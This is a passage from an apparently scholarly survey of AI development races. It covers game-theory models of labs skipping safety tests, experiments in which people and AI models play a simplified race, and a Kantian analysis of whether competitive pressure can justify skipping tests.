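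In a short race the prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two careful developers share the prize and average B/2W each per round. Two careless developers finish s times sooner but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so they average (1 − p)sB/2W each. The careful pair therefore does better if p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize, averaging (1 − p)sB/W, and the careful one gets none of it. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, being careful earns more only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), and imitation favours careful developers above that threshold.

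If careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are about 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues conclude that above 78%, developers become careful without regulation. They also conclude that regulation helps between 33% and 78%, where developers would all do better being careful but become careless without it, and that below 33%, compulsory safety lowers developers' average payoff.

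The middle range contains two of the games from the two-lab case. With the same speed advantage, and counting only the prize, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 67% and an assurance game from there to 78%. In the assurance game, developers who trusted one another to be careful would have no reason to cheat, so a reliable way to verify safety work might be enough to prevent cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, they would cheat even with that trust, and only a change in the payoffs, such as a fine, would stop them.

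Regulation helps over a wider range of conditions when there are more developers, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one who wins. In long races, by contrast, regular earnings matter more than the distant prize, a careless developer has many rounds in which someone may catch it, and careful behaviour usually spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which developers are more careful than is good for them as a group. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022), writing for general readers, conclude that the races due to end soonest most need regulation and that a single rule for all races would work badly.

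The case against regulating low-risk races depends on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average payoff. In the example above, a 30% chance of a setback counts as low risk, and speed gives the higher average payoff. That may be a reasonable way to judge the race if a setback means that a company loses its own investment, but not if it means an attack on a hospital's computers. Han and colleagues checked that their short-race results hold when the racers share the damage, but this still omits harm to people outside the race.

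### When a disaster would ruin the racers too

Some recent models consider disasters that would end the profits of every competing company. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. Either firm can stop development permanently, but both risk disaster as long as one continues. If the risk is low, a firm does best by continuing, regardless of what its rival does, but if the risk is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too, as in an assurance game.

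Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the second case with remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when someone asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, because it too prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two games differ in whether the lab would keep its word once it was sure its rivals had stopped.

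If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will notice and follow. If they find out slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm also has less reason to stop if it thinks its rival may be the kind that never does, and when trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

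*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, allows firms to pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety. The paper compares two possible equilibria, racing and keeping pace with safety. Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only keeping pace is at high risk. In one intermediate-risk example, a leader whose rival races earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, a small difference but enough to make it race.

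The threat of a future race can sustain restraint in this model, as the grim trigger does in the two-lab case. If firms observe each other instantly, the threat works whenever they do at least as well under permanent restraint as under permanent racing, because a firm that cheats gains nothing before its rival responds. If they see only released models, a firm can build a hidden lead. At intermediate risk, restraint then lasts only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. Long tests before release lengthen this delay, which complicates the case for them. Labs could reduce the problem by telling each other about models still under test.

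Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons that labs race. Each lab wants the prize for leading, and each counts only its own share of the risk that its speed creates. In an illustrative scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research speed lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one lab slows down, its rivals slow down less than they would under a shared limit, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

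Gan finds that the prize accounts for most of the difference in that scenario, though its share falls to 44% on average if the starting risk is 25%. These figures partly reflect the set-up, because Gan chose how strong the competition was so that racing labs would devote half their computing power to research. The model also concerns the speed of research, not tests before release. Still, the results suggest that compulsory safety work has a limited effect when nothing restrains speed. Requiring every lab to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. Gan makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

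### Which game real labs are playing

Nobody has measured the payoffs of real developers, but several facts would show which game they are in.

How much a lab gains by skipping tests depends on how valuable it is to release first. Releasing eight weeks earlier matters a great deal if the first release wins lasting contracts, or if the new model speeds up work on the next one. It matters less if customers switch freely between suppliers. Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart can support either view. Eight weeks could change who leads, but the lead may not be worth much because it changes hands so often.

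An unsafe release also has a commercial cost, through lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal. In the two-lab case, skipping raises the chance of serious harm by three percentage points. If the prisoner's dilemma payoffs leave out the lab's own losses from such harm, those losses would have to exceed 33 units, about eleven times what a lab earns when both test, to cancel the gain of 1 from skipping. Bankruptcy caps a company's losses at what it is worth, so a company worth less than 33 units would still expect to earn more by skipping.

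Whether skipping tests pays depends on when the losses fall as well as how large they are. If every lab that skips faces the same penalty, and it is large enough, testing is the best choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty falls mainly on a lab that skips alone, because buyers can compare its model with a tested one, the labs are in an assurance game. If the heavy losses come only when both labs skip, they are in a game of chicken.

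Much also depends on who bears the harm. Fraud or harassment by a model's users may do its developer almost no harm. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that if humans lost control of a superintelligent AI, the country that built it would suffer with everyone else. A lab that believes this about its own model has a selfish reason for caution, but it has reason to be cautious alone only if its restraint would help. The game resembles chicken if one careful lab can avert the disaster, and is closer to assurance if a careless rival would cause it anyway.

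Finally, labs need to know whether their rivals test. If Lab A sees only Lab B's finished model, it cannot judge whether Lab B's chance of testing is above two-thirds, or retaliate if Lab B skips. Outside testers who confirm that an evaluation took place could therefore change a lab's best reply in the assurance game. Their confirmation would not change it in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where skipping is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to test.

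### Why a best reply is not a moral verdict

A best reply is best only for the player who makes it, judged by that player's own payoffs. The same reasoning would apply to two factory owners who save money by dumping waste in a river. Dumping may be each owner's dominant choice, but the people downstream still have grounds to object. They aren't players, because they make no choice in the game, and their losses affect the owners' decisions only if something makes the owners pay for those losses or care about them.

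The effect is easy to see in the two-lab prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each harmful release costs outsiders 100 units. With a 1% risk for a tested model and 4% for an untested one, their expected losses are as follows:

| | Combined payoff of the labs | Expected loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs test | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| One lab tests | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neither lab tests | 4 | 8 | −4 |

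Raising the harm from 100 units to 100,000 would make the last two columns far worse but would not change either lab's best replies. In most of the race models, too, harm to outsiders does not affect the labs' choices. Fudenberg and Koh note that the firms in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted any of the losses to society. Gan's common rule likewise maximises the labs' joint payoff, which excludes losses to anyone else.

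Cooperation between the labs does not necessarily solve this problem. If each lab's payoff from mutual skipping were 3.5 instead of 2, they would have no dilemma. Both would prefer that neither test, and perfect trust would only help them reach that outcome. The expected loss to outsiders would still be four times what it is when both test.

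## How do people and AI models behave in experimental AI races?

Researchers have paid people to play a simplified AI race to see how they behave, and have since had AI models play the same game. Other experiments test whether people decide that an act is morally wrong by asking themselves what would happen if everyone felt free to do it.

### People in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them to play rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and immediately paid slightly more. They then saw each other's choices. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

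Unsafe choices also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The best strategy depends heavily on the maximum risk. In the 10% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 they would get by always choosing Safe. In the 60% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect only 27 each. If each player had to choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole race, both the 60% and the 90% versions would be assurance games. Safe would be the better choice in the 60% version only if the rival was at least 68% likely to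 choose it, but in the 90% version a 3% chance would be enough.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group, and their choice of gamble did not reliably predict how they raced. The researchers added the 10% group later because the first results did not fit their model. That group chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a modest but statistically significant difference from the other two.

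Fernández Domingos and Han then explored 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round onwards, looking for other patterns with logistic regression. This method estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an Unsafe choice. A coefficient of b multiplies the odds by e^b.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the fullest regression its coefficient was 0.607, so a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it later, but in this regression the coefficient of 0.217 was not statistically significant at the usual level.

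The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (coefficient on lead = −0.296). This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to choose it again.

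The researchers' preregistered analysis also gave weaker results. It allowed each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, and the coefficient for the rival's last move fell to 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent response to rivals may therefore reflect differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, not measured effects of one move on the next.

To explain the patterns, they modelled a population of players who copy strategies that earn more. It contains four strategies:

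- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

When earnings strongly influence whom players copy, Always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60%, and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Always Safe does badly throughout, because a rival can play Unsafe once, stay half a step ahead and win at almost no risk. Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% partly because it stays half a step behind an Unsafe rival, so it never wins and never faces the setback.

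This version of the model predicts a collapse in Unsafe play between 60% and 90%, but no collapse occurred. The model comes close to the real results only when earnings have little influence on copying and players often switch strategies at random. It may therefore explain why people behaved as they did, but this fit is not strong evidence that it does.

### What the race leaves out

The most important moral difference between this game and a real release is who bears the risk. Skipping tests in the two-lab case endangers outsiders. Playing Unsafe in the experiment may have been imprudent, but players risked only their own earnings, under rules that the rival had also accepted. The results therefore cannot show how willing people are to endanger others for a competitive advantage. People might take more care with strangers' safety than with a £2 prize, or less care because someone else would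 be harmed by the mistake.

The experiment also differs from real AI development because only winners could suffer a setback, while a lab in last place can still hurt people with an untested model. A player who was far behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe unless they caught up, which by itself gives people who are losing a reason to speed up.

Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased Unsafe play. Some people might have played Unsafe as often in a race against the clock. And because players saw each other's moves, the results do not show how people respond when they don't know whether a rival has skipped safety testing.

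The experiment makes it more plausible that one developer skipping safety tests encourages another to skip them too, at least when the second can see the first do it. The strength of that tendency in a company is unknown. The participants decided alone, within two minutes, and for small sums, whereas a release decision involves many people and can bring lawsuits.

### AI models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the race with seven AI models, each playing against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and the three Gemini models did so between 73% and 83% of the time.

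The AI models also responded differently to risk. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices by people, by the five AI models for which Pham and colleagues break down the figures, and in the four-strategy model when earnings strongly influence copying. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
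| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Four-strategy prediction | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. It almost always chose Unsafe when risk was low and almost never when risk was high. Choosing Unsafe at low risk was not necessarily reckless, because when the maximum risk is 10%, two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe.

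GPT-5.4-nano's average rates are close to the human ones, but Pham and colleagues found that different information predicted its moves. For people, the rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in predicting the next choice, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People also played in more varied ways. When the researchers sorted similar sequences of play into eleven groups, human players appeared in all of them, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) similarly reports that nine open-weight models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could resemble people as a group without resembling them individually.

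Pham and colleagues argue that researchers should check that a model can follow the game before interpreting its moves as strategy. They put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and looked up the payoffs for a single round without error. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22.2% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. The test shows that a model can know the rules and still fail to work out how moves affect the race. Qwen was not one of the seven models in the main comparison, so these results don't establish whether those models had the same problem.

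Wording affected the models too. The researchers told some of them to play an executive with one of six attitudes to risk, from cautious to risk-seeking. Changing the label from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to their Unsafe play. The researchers treat the label as an instruction the models follow, not as evidence that they have stable attitudes to risk.

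GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time in races with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time, respectively. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with group size, so these trials cannot isolate the effect of adding players.

Without a special label, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe more often when it was last (33.1%) than when it was leading (19.7%). With a strongly risk-seeking label, it played Unsafe less often when it was last (50.2%) than when it was leading (63.2%). Pham and colleagues suggest that this reversal may arise because frequent Unsafe play puts a player in the lead, not because leading makes it bolder. The same problem makes the human results on race position harder to interpret.

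These results come from particular models under particular instructions, and they are little evidence of what a company's managers would do. The player also still bears the risk in the game.

### Judging an act by what would happen if everyone did it

People often object to someone skipping a shared duty by asking, "What if everyone did that?" Psychologists call this way of judging universalisation. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether people reason this way. On their account, people imagine everyone feeling free to do the act, not everyone doing it. A society couldn't function if everyone were a dentist, but everyone can be free to become one because few want to.

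The researchers focused on threshold problems, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it but disastrous if many do. In their main story, a man called John wants to use a powerful new fishing hook at a lake shared by 20 holidaymakers. The fish survive if fewer than three people use the hook and die out if more than seven do. John knows that nobody else will use it, so he will do no damage by using it.

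In one version, the others have no interest in the hook. In another, they would all like to use it but hold back to protect the fish. John's act has the same consequences in both, yet 76% of people found it acceptable in the first version and only 44% in the second. Another experiment kept the others' interest the same but varied the danger to the fish. When no number of hooks could harm the fish, 93% accepted John's act, compared with 51% when harm began above a certain number.

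People also considered whether universal use would hurt anyone other than John. In a further version, he runs a tour boat and wants to use a motor oil that would destroy the fish if everyone used it. This would hurt the fishermen but not him. Acceptance still fell from 71% when the fishermen had no interest in using the oil to 42% when they did. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles the moral problem of skipping tests, where a developer may profit from a practice that harms others.

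But only a minority showed this way of thinking. When Levine and colleagues gave each participant several versions of the hook story, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to endanger the fish. Children aged four to eleven showed a similar tendency on average, but about 79% of those who heard two versions gave the same answer to both.

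Later evidence comes from *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), in which Awad and colleagues asked people when someone may jump a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, Le Pargneux's 2025 review of this research, reports that acceptance was most closely related to how bad things would be if people could always jump the queue for that reason. This is a correlation, and Le Pargneux describes the field as still in its infancy.

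These findings only partly fit the competitive-pressure argument. John does what everyone else refrains from doing, so he resembles a lab that skips tests while its rivals run them. The hook experiments did not test what people think of someone in the position of a lab that skips tests because its rivals already do. The two-lab case also has no threshold, because each untested release adds its own risk. People can object to even one such release because it endangers someone, without imagining that every lab did the same.

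Researchers have also tried universalisation on AI models. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five copies of a model shared a fishery for 12 simulated months. Similar trials used a pasture and a polluted river. Even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only about 53% of runs. Adding one newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut this to 33%. The fisheries lasted significantly longer when the researchers prompted the models to consider what would happen if everyone took too much.

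Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the work with three runs per setting. They found that large models could sustain the fishery with or without the prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. The prompt raised a moral question, but it also stated the largest catch that each agent could take without shrinking the stock if all did the same. The smaller models may have improved because they didn't have to calculate that limit themselves.

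## Can a developer will that everyone skip tests when competition presses?

The people in Levine and colleagues' experiments judged an act partly by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) asked the stricter question of whether a person can will, without contradiction, that everyone do it. His Formula of Universal Law permits people to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives its form as doing A in circumstances C to bring about end E.

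### Kant's two tests

In one of Kant's examples, a man who needs money gets a loan by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises and he would get nothing. Commentators call this a contradiction in conception. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, interprets it as a practical contradiction, meaning that the act would stop serving its purpose if everyone with that purpose did the same. John Stuart Mill had complained that Kant showed only that universal wrongdoing would have consequences nobody would choose. On Korsgaard's reading, the problem is that the man's own plan would fail, because it works only if most people keep their promises. He therefore cannot will both that everyone copy him and that he get the money.

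Other interpreters look for a logical contradiction, such as a world where everyone makes a kind of promise that no longer exists. Korsgaard objects that this reading works only for acts that depend on a shared practice. Killing remains possible however many people kill, and so does releasing an untested model. If skipping tests fails the conception test, it must be because skipping them no longer achieves its purpose when everyone does it.

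Some maxims pass the conception test but produce a contradiction in the will. Kant's example is a policy of never helping others. Everyone could follow it and still save the effort of helping. But Korsgaard suggests that anyone who wills anything also wills to be effective in pursuing ends, and a world without help would frustrate that. *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Kleingeld, 2017) compares this with Onora O'Neill's argument from human vulnerability. O'Neill argues that people know they often need help to survive as agents at all, so they cannot consistently will a world in which nobody gives any.

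A developer that skips safety testing might be acting on any of four maxims:

- **To gain a lead:** when a model is ready, I will skip its tests in order to get ahead of my rivals.
- **Because rivals skip:** when my rivals skip their tests, I will skip mine in order to keep level.
- **Because rivals might skip:** when my rivals might skip their tests, I will skip mine in order not to fall behind.
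- **To survive:** when testing would end my company, I will skip the tests in order to save it.

### Would skipping still work if every lab did it?

In the two-lab case, skipping tests puts Lab A eight weeks ahead only if Lab B tests. If both skip, they release at the same time and neither gains a lead, so the maxim of skipping to gain a lead defeats itself. Korsgaard thinks the conception test works best against people who make an exception of themselves in this way. Lab A's advantage depends on Lab B's caution, just as a liar's depends on other people's honesty. Kleingeld locates the contradiction between willing a maxim as one's own and willing it as a law for all. The maxim fails on this account too, because a lab cannot will both its own head start and a law under which no lab gets one.

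This verdict is less secure than it looks, because the same reasoning would count against anyone who competes to win. The maxim "To get rich, I will finish first" would also fail, since not everyone can finish first. In *Kantian Free Riding*, Wieland (2024) adopts the philosopher Richard McCarty's solution of moving the comparison into the purpose, as in "To finish first, I will run as hard as I can." Everyone can run as hard as they can, and any of them might still win. A lab could similarly resolve to finish first by releasing as early as possible, without tests. If every lab did so, the one with the fastest engineers might still lead, but skipping tests would not have contributed to its lead, since every lab had skipped them. The maxim therefore defeats itself if the lab's purpose is to gain a head start by skipping tests, but it passes if the lab only means to compete at full speed. In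 that case, the will test has to settle the matter.

The maxim of skipping tests because rivals skip them can be universalized more easily. A lab that follows it wants to keep level with its rivals, and it would still be level if every lab did the same. If all labs began by testing, they would never have reason to act on the maxim, but that doesn't make it contradictory. Korsgaard's discussion of charity shows why. If everyone helped the poor, there might be no poor left to help, but that would fulfil the helpers' purpose.

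The maxim could still fail if mutual skipping ruined the market. Wieland counts an agent's implicit purposes as well as the stated one, and a lab presumably wants to keep up with its rivals so it can keep selling models. Universal skipping would defeat that purpose under the chicken payoffs, where both labs get nothing if both skip, but under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs each still gets 2. Whether the maxim passes the conception test can therefore depend on which game the labs are playing.

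A developer can also will, on the same terms, that everyone skip tests because rivals *might* skip them. But then no lab would ever test, since that possibility never goes away. Labs that skipped only when rivals actually did could go on testing indefinitely.

Skipping tests to survive would work only in some cases if every struggling lab did it. If Lab A would run out of cash during the eight weeks of testing, skipping saves it even if other struggling labs skip too. If Lab A would instead lose its customers to Lab B, and Lab B is also desperate enough to skip, Lab A gains no time on Lab B and may not survive. Each untested release would also put pressure on the next-weakest lab, until testing threatened companies that could once have survived it.

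Any of the four maxims is harder to will as a universal law if the lab lets customers believe that it ran the tests. The lab is then like Kant's borrower, who was also in financial need and falsely promised to repay a loan. If every lab under pressure falsely reported that it had tested its models, buyers would stop believing the reports, and a false report would gain a lab nothing.

### Could a developer will the world that results?

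A developer depends on other people's care as much as anyone does. Its employees take medicines and board aircraft they cannot inspect. Careless AI development can also hurt the developer, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Suppose ten labs each release one model, with the same risks as in the two-lab case. The chance that at least one model causes serious harm is about 10% if all ten labs test (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 34% if none does (1 − 0.96¹⁰).

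Korsgaard describes the Formula of Universal Law as a test of whether a reason is sufficient. If competition is a sufficient reason for an AI lab to skip a safety test, it also seems sufficient for a drug company or an airline to skip one.

The maxim of skipping tests because rivals might skip them clearly fails the will test. If everyone acted on it, an airline could omit an inspection without evidence, just because another airline might be omitting it. Firms in every competitive industry could drop any precaution that put them at a disadvantage. A developer that needs safe buildings, medicines and software to pursue its own plans cannot consistently will this.

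A maxim of skipping tests when rivals actually skip them is harder to reject than one of skipping them on the mere suspicion that rivals do. A manager might reasonably will that firms may drop a burden such as a voluntary limit on advertising once others have shirked it. But safety tests protect people who have shirked nothing. A manager taking a new drug would want its maker to test it even if a competing maker did not test its own. Under this maxim, one careless firm would release all its rivals from testing, and they would release theirs. The maxim probably still fails wherever the tests guard against serious harm.

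The maxim of skipping safety tests to survive would let companies do so just when they are close to bankruptcy and have least to lose from an accident. Although a company's survival may matter to its manager, she can find other work and make other plans after a bankruptcy, whereas someone who dies in an accident can do neither. Human agency requires staying alive, but not keeping a particular company. A developer might therefore be able to will that everyone follow the maxim where the danger was slight, but not where it was grave. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes similarly thinks that businesses must obey certain laws even if they fail as a result.

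| Maxim | Conception test | Will test |
|---|---|---|
| Skip to gain a lead | Fails if the lead is meant to come from skipping | Fails where serious harm is possible |
| Skip because rivals skip | Passes unless mutual skipping ruins the market | Probably fails where serious harm is possible |
| Skip because rivals might skip | Passes unless mutual skipping ruins the market | Fails |
| Skip to survive | Depends on why testing threatens the company | Fails where serious harm is possible |

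A lab might accept these verdicts and still claim some freedom to skip tests. On the standard account, a maxim that fails the conception test violates a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for convenience. A maxim that fails only the will test violates an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, which applies only sometimes and to some extent. A lab could therefore say that it tests most of its models, as a generous person helps most of the time. Korsgaard sees the same difficulty with violence. The duty not to kill is plainly strict, but deriving it from the will test alone would make it an imperfect duty.

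*Why positive duties cannot be derived from Kant's Formula of Universal Law* argues that universalisation may show what people must refrain from doing, but not what they must do. The duty to test survives this objection because it is a duty to refrain from releasing an untested model, and a lab that releases nothing does not have to test anything. However, this does not explain why the duty should be strict, which needs support from elsewhere in Kant's theory.

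### Which maxim is the lab acting on?

Critics have long complained that people can pass Kant's tests by choosing a convenient description of their actions. *You Kant Dismiss Universalizability*, a 2014 blog post, imagines a restaurant owner who fires a waiter for being homophobic. If the owner's maxim is to fire people whose politics he dislikes, everyone's job opportunities would halve if all employers adopted it. If his maxim is to fire people who discriminate against minorities, he can will that all employers adopt it. A lab could likewise describe skipping tests as streamlining a release, or limit its maxim to companies of exactly its own size and age.

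One way to remove irrelevant details from a maxim is to ask whether the agent would act differently if those details changed. Wieland gives the example of a person drinking coffee in the morning. If she would drink water just as readily, her maxim is about thirst, not coffee. Similarly, if Lab A would still skip testing after learning that Lab B was testing, "because rivals skip" is not part of its maxim, and it is really skipping to gain a lead.

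In the prisoner's dilemma, but not in the assurance game, a purely self-interested lab would skip tests even if its rivals ran them. Competition also pushes hardest towards skipping in the prisoner's dilemma, so such a lab has the weakest claim to be acting on the more defensible maxim when the pressure to skip is greatest.

But the same procedure also allows conditions that serve only to protect the agent. Wieland points out that a slaveholder would probably give up slavery if others were likely to enslave him. The slaveholder could therefore avoid a contradiction by adding "as long as nobody enslaves me" to his maxim. Similarly, a lab could resolve to skip tests only as long as enough rivals run them. McCarty's *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) argues that suitable conditions can rescue innocent maxims without rescuing bad ones. Wieland is not convinced. He imagines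 1,000 fishers who must clean a polluted lake to save their livelihood. If each fisher stayed at home only when enough others were cleaning, the lake would still be clean and the maxim would pass, even though a fisher who acts on it is plainly taking advantage of the rest.

The blog post proposes that people universalise their way of choosing maxims as well as the maxims. A lab that writes an exception to suit itself must then imagine every rival doing the same, until the exceptions cover everyone. The post acknowledges that this would not restrain a tyrant too powerful to fear retaliation. A dominant lab might feel similarly safe from its rivals' carelessness. Kantians can reply that what a person can will does not depend on individual taste or circumstances. O'Neill's argument, for example, rests on a vulnerability that all humans share, and no amount of money would reliably protect a lab's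 staff from an engineered pandemic.

### The tennis-court objection

Even with an accurate description, the conception test seems to condemn innocent behaviour. In an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, someone plays tennis on Sunday morning to avoid waiting for a court. If everyone with that aim did so, the courts would be full and the plan would fail, but nobody thinks the player is doing wrong. Similarly, an AI lab that launches in August because its rivals launch in September relies on them not choosing August too.

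The philosopher Allen Wood concludes that the practical-contradiction test cannot distinguish free riding from harmless coordination unless another principle first establishes a duty to cooperate. If he is right, the fact that no developer would gain a lead if everyone skipped tests does not explain why skipping them to gain a lead is wrong.

Thomas Pogge, another philosopher, suggests imagining that everyone feels morally free to do the act, and that only those who want to do it will. Levine and colleagues' participants seem to have judged John's fishing hook in a similar way. On this test, someone can play tennis on Sunday morning because most people don't want to and the courts stay free, but a lab that skips testing to save eight weeks would probably lose its lead because many other labs would like to save the time too. Wieland doubts that anyone can know what people would do in a world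 so different from the real one. He also thinks the fault lies in the agent's attitude to what other people want, rather than in what they want, where Pogge looks for it.

For Wieland, the important question is whether the agent's conduct depends on other people's preferences. The ordinary tennis player goes on Sunday *unless* too many others would also prefer that time, so the courts would stay free if everyone did the same. The free-riding fisher refuses to clean *regardless* of whether others would also prefer to stay at home, and if everyone did that, the lake would stay dirty. A tennis player who insisted on Sunday morning whatever anyone else wanted would share the fisher's indifference to others, and Wieland accepts that this player would be acting wrongly too.

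The relevant preference is whether someone wants to bear the burden, not whether she wants to do her duty. A fisher who cleans the lake out of a sense of duty may still wish she had the weekend free, and the free rider must take that wish into account. People also can't simply accept the preferences others appear to have. Wieland discusses a selfish husband whose wife says she prefers to do all the housework. Oppression may have shaped that preference, so he has to make a real effort to find out what she wants.

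Wieland's account, which does not discuss AI, applies easily to a lab that skips testing to gain a lead. Lab B tests its model even though it would also like to start selling it eight weeks earlier. If Lab A skips testing anyway, it treats its own wish to avoid the delay as more important than Lab B's identical wish. Skipping might be fair to a rival that did not mind the delay, perhaps because it wanted the test results for its own research, but such rivals must be rare.

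A lab that skips testing because its rivals do is in a different position, since its decision depends on what they do, not on what they prefer. Wieland regards people who will cooperate if others do as well-intentioned, and distinguishes them from free riders. Lab A fits that description only if it would test once assured that Lab B was testing. A lab that skips on mere suspicion has not sought that assurance, though it could ask its rivals what they are doing and what they would prefer. Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks about a joint pause suggest that asking has some chance of success.

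Wieland's account needs an addition to settle the ethics of testing, because his fishers harm one another, whereas labs that skip tests mainly endanger outsiders. If Labs A and B would both prefer that neither of them test, each could skip testing and fully respect the other's wishes while endangering the public. Wieland notes that people, such as slaveholders, can also fail to consider whether others want to be treated in a certain way. If outsiders' preferences count, Lab A has to ask whether they would accept a 4% risk of serious harm instead of 1% so that it can release a model sooner. Some might, because they want the model, but most would presumably refuse. A lab that never considers the question shows them the same indifference that Wieland condemns.

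### Does skipping use people merely as means?

Kant's Formula of Humanity centres on this concern for other people. It requires everyone to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means people's capacity to choose their own ends by reason. The formula allows people to use others as a means if they also treat them as ends. A passenger, for example, uses a taxi driver but respects him by paying a price he has agreed to.

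Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, derives a test from Kant's remark that the victim of a false promise cannot possibly agree to it. People can assent to an action only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. This test is stricter than asking whether they would mind. A lender who would gladly have given the money away still had no chance to choose, because the borrower hid that he would not repay it.

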